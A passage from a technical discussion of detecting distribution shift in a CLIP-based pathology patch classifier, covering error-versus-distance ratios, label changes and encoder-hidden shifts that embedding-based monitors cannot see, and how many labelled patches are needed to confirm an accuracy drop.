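Both changes are proportional to a, so the ratio of the rise in error to the rise in distance is fixed at (E* − E)/(D* − D). This ratio differs between faults and can be zero or negative. Guan and Zhou's two hospitals are an example, with AUC in place of error. Mixing in more patches from the fourth hospital's scanner would lower the AUC, but mixing in more from the fifth's would not.

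An operator can estimate the multiple in advance for faults that are easy to imitate, such as blur or a colour cast, by applying them to labelled reference images held out from the fit and measuring both the distances and the errors. For faults that grow stronger, repeating this at several strengths gives a curve of error against distance. The curve applies only to that fault, so the operator also has to identify which fault has occurred, perhaps from the direction in which the average embedding moved.

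If the right labels themselves change, the error integral gains a second term. With e′(x) for the new error rate at x,

$$\Delta=\int e(x)\,\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)\,dx+\int \bigl(e'(x)-e(x)\bigr)\,q(x)\,dx$$

Suppose pathologists adopt a new rule that relabels 5% of patches from normal to tumour, and the model had classified all of those patches as normal. Its accuracy falls by five points, but the images, embeddings and confidences are unchanged, so the distance, the confidence index and every disagreement test return the same results as before. Nguyen and colleagues list this kind of change as undetectable without labels from the new data.

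A covariate shift can also lower accuracy without being detected if the encoder hides it. Suppose CLIP gives faint tumours almost the same embeddings as normal tissue, and faint tumours become more common. The distribution of embeddings does not change. But a larger share of the patches with those embeddings are now tumours, so p(y|z) has changed although p(y|x) has not. No method that uses only the embeddings can detect this shift, though one that examines the pixels might.

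After an alarm, a small labelled sample can be used to check whether accuracy has fallen. In the two-region example, the error rate rose from 5.8% to 21%. If a pathologist checks 50 randomly chosen patches and the hospital acts on seven or more errors, it will detect this rise about 92% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The sample has to be random, because checking only the patches with the largest distances would measure the error rate on just those patches. Smaller rises require many more labels, about 1,300 to detect a rise from 5.8% to 7.8% with 90% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate.
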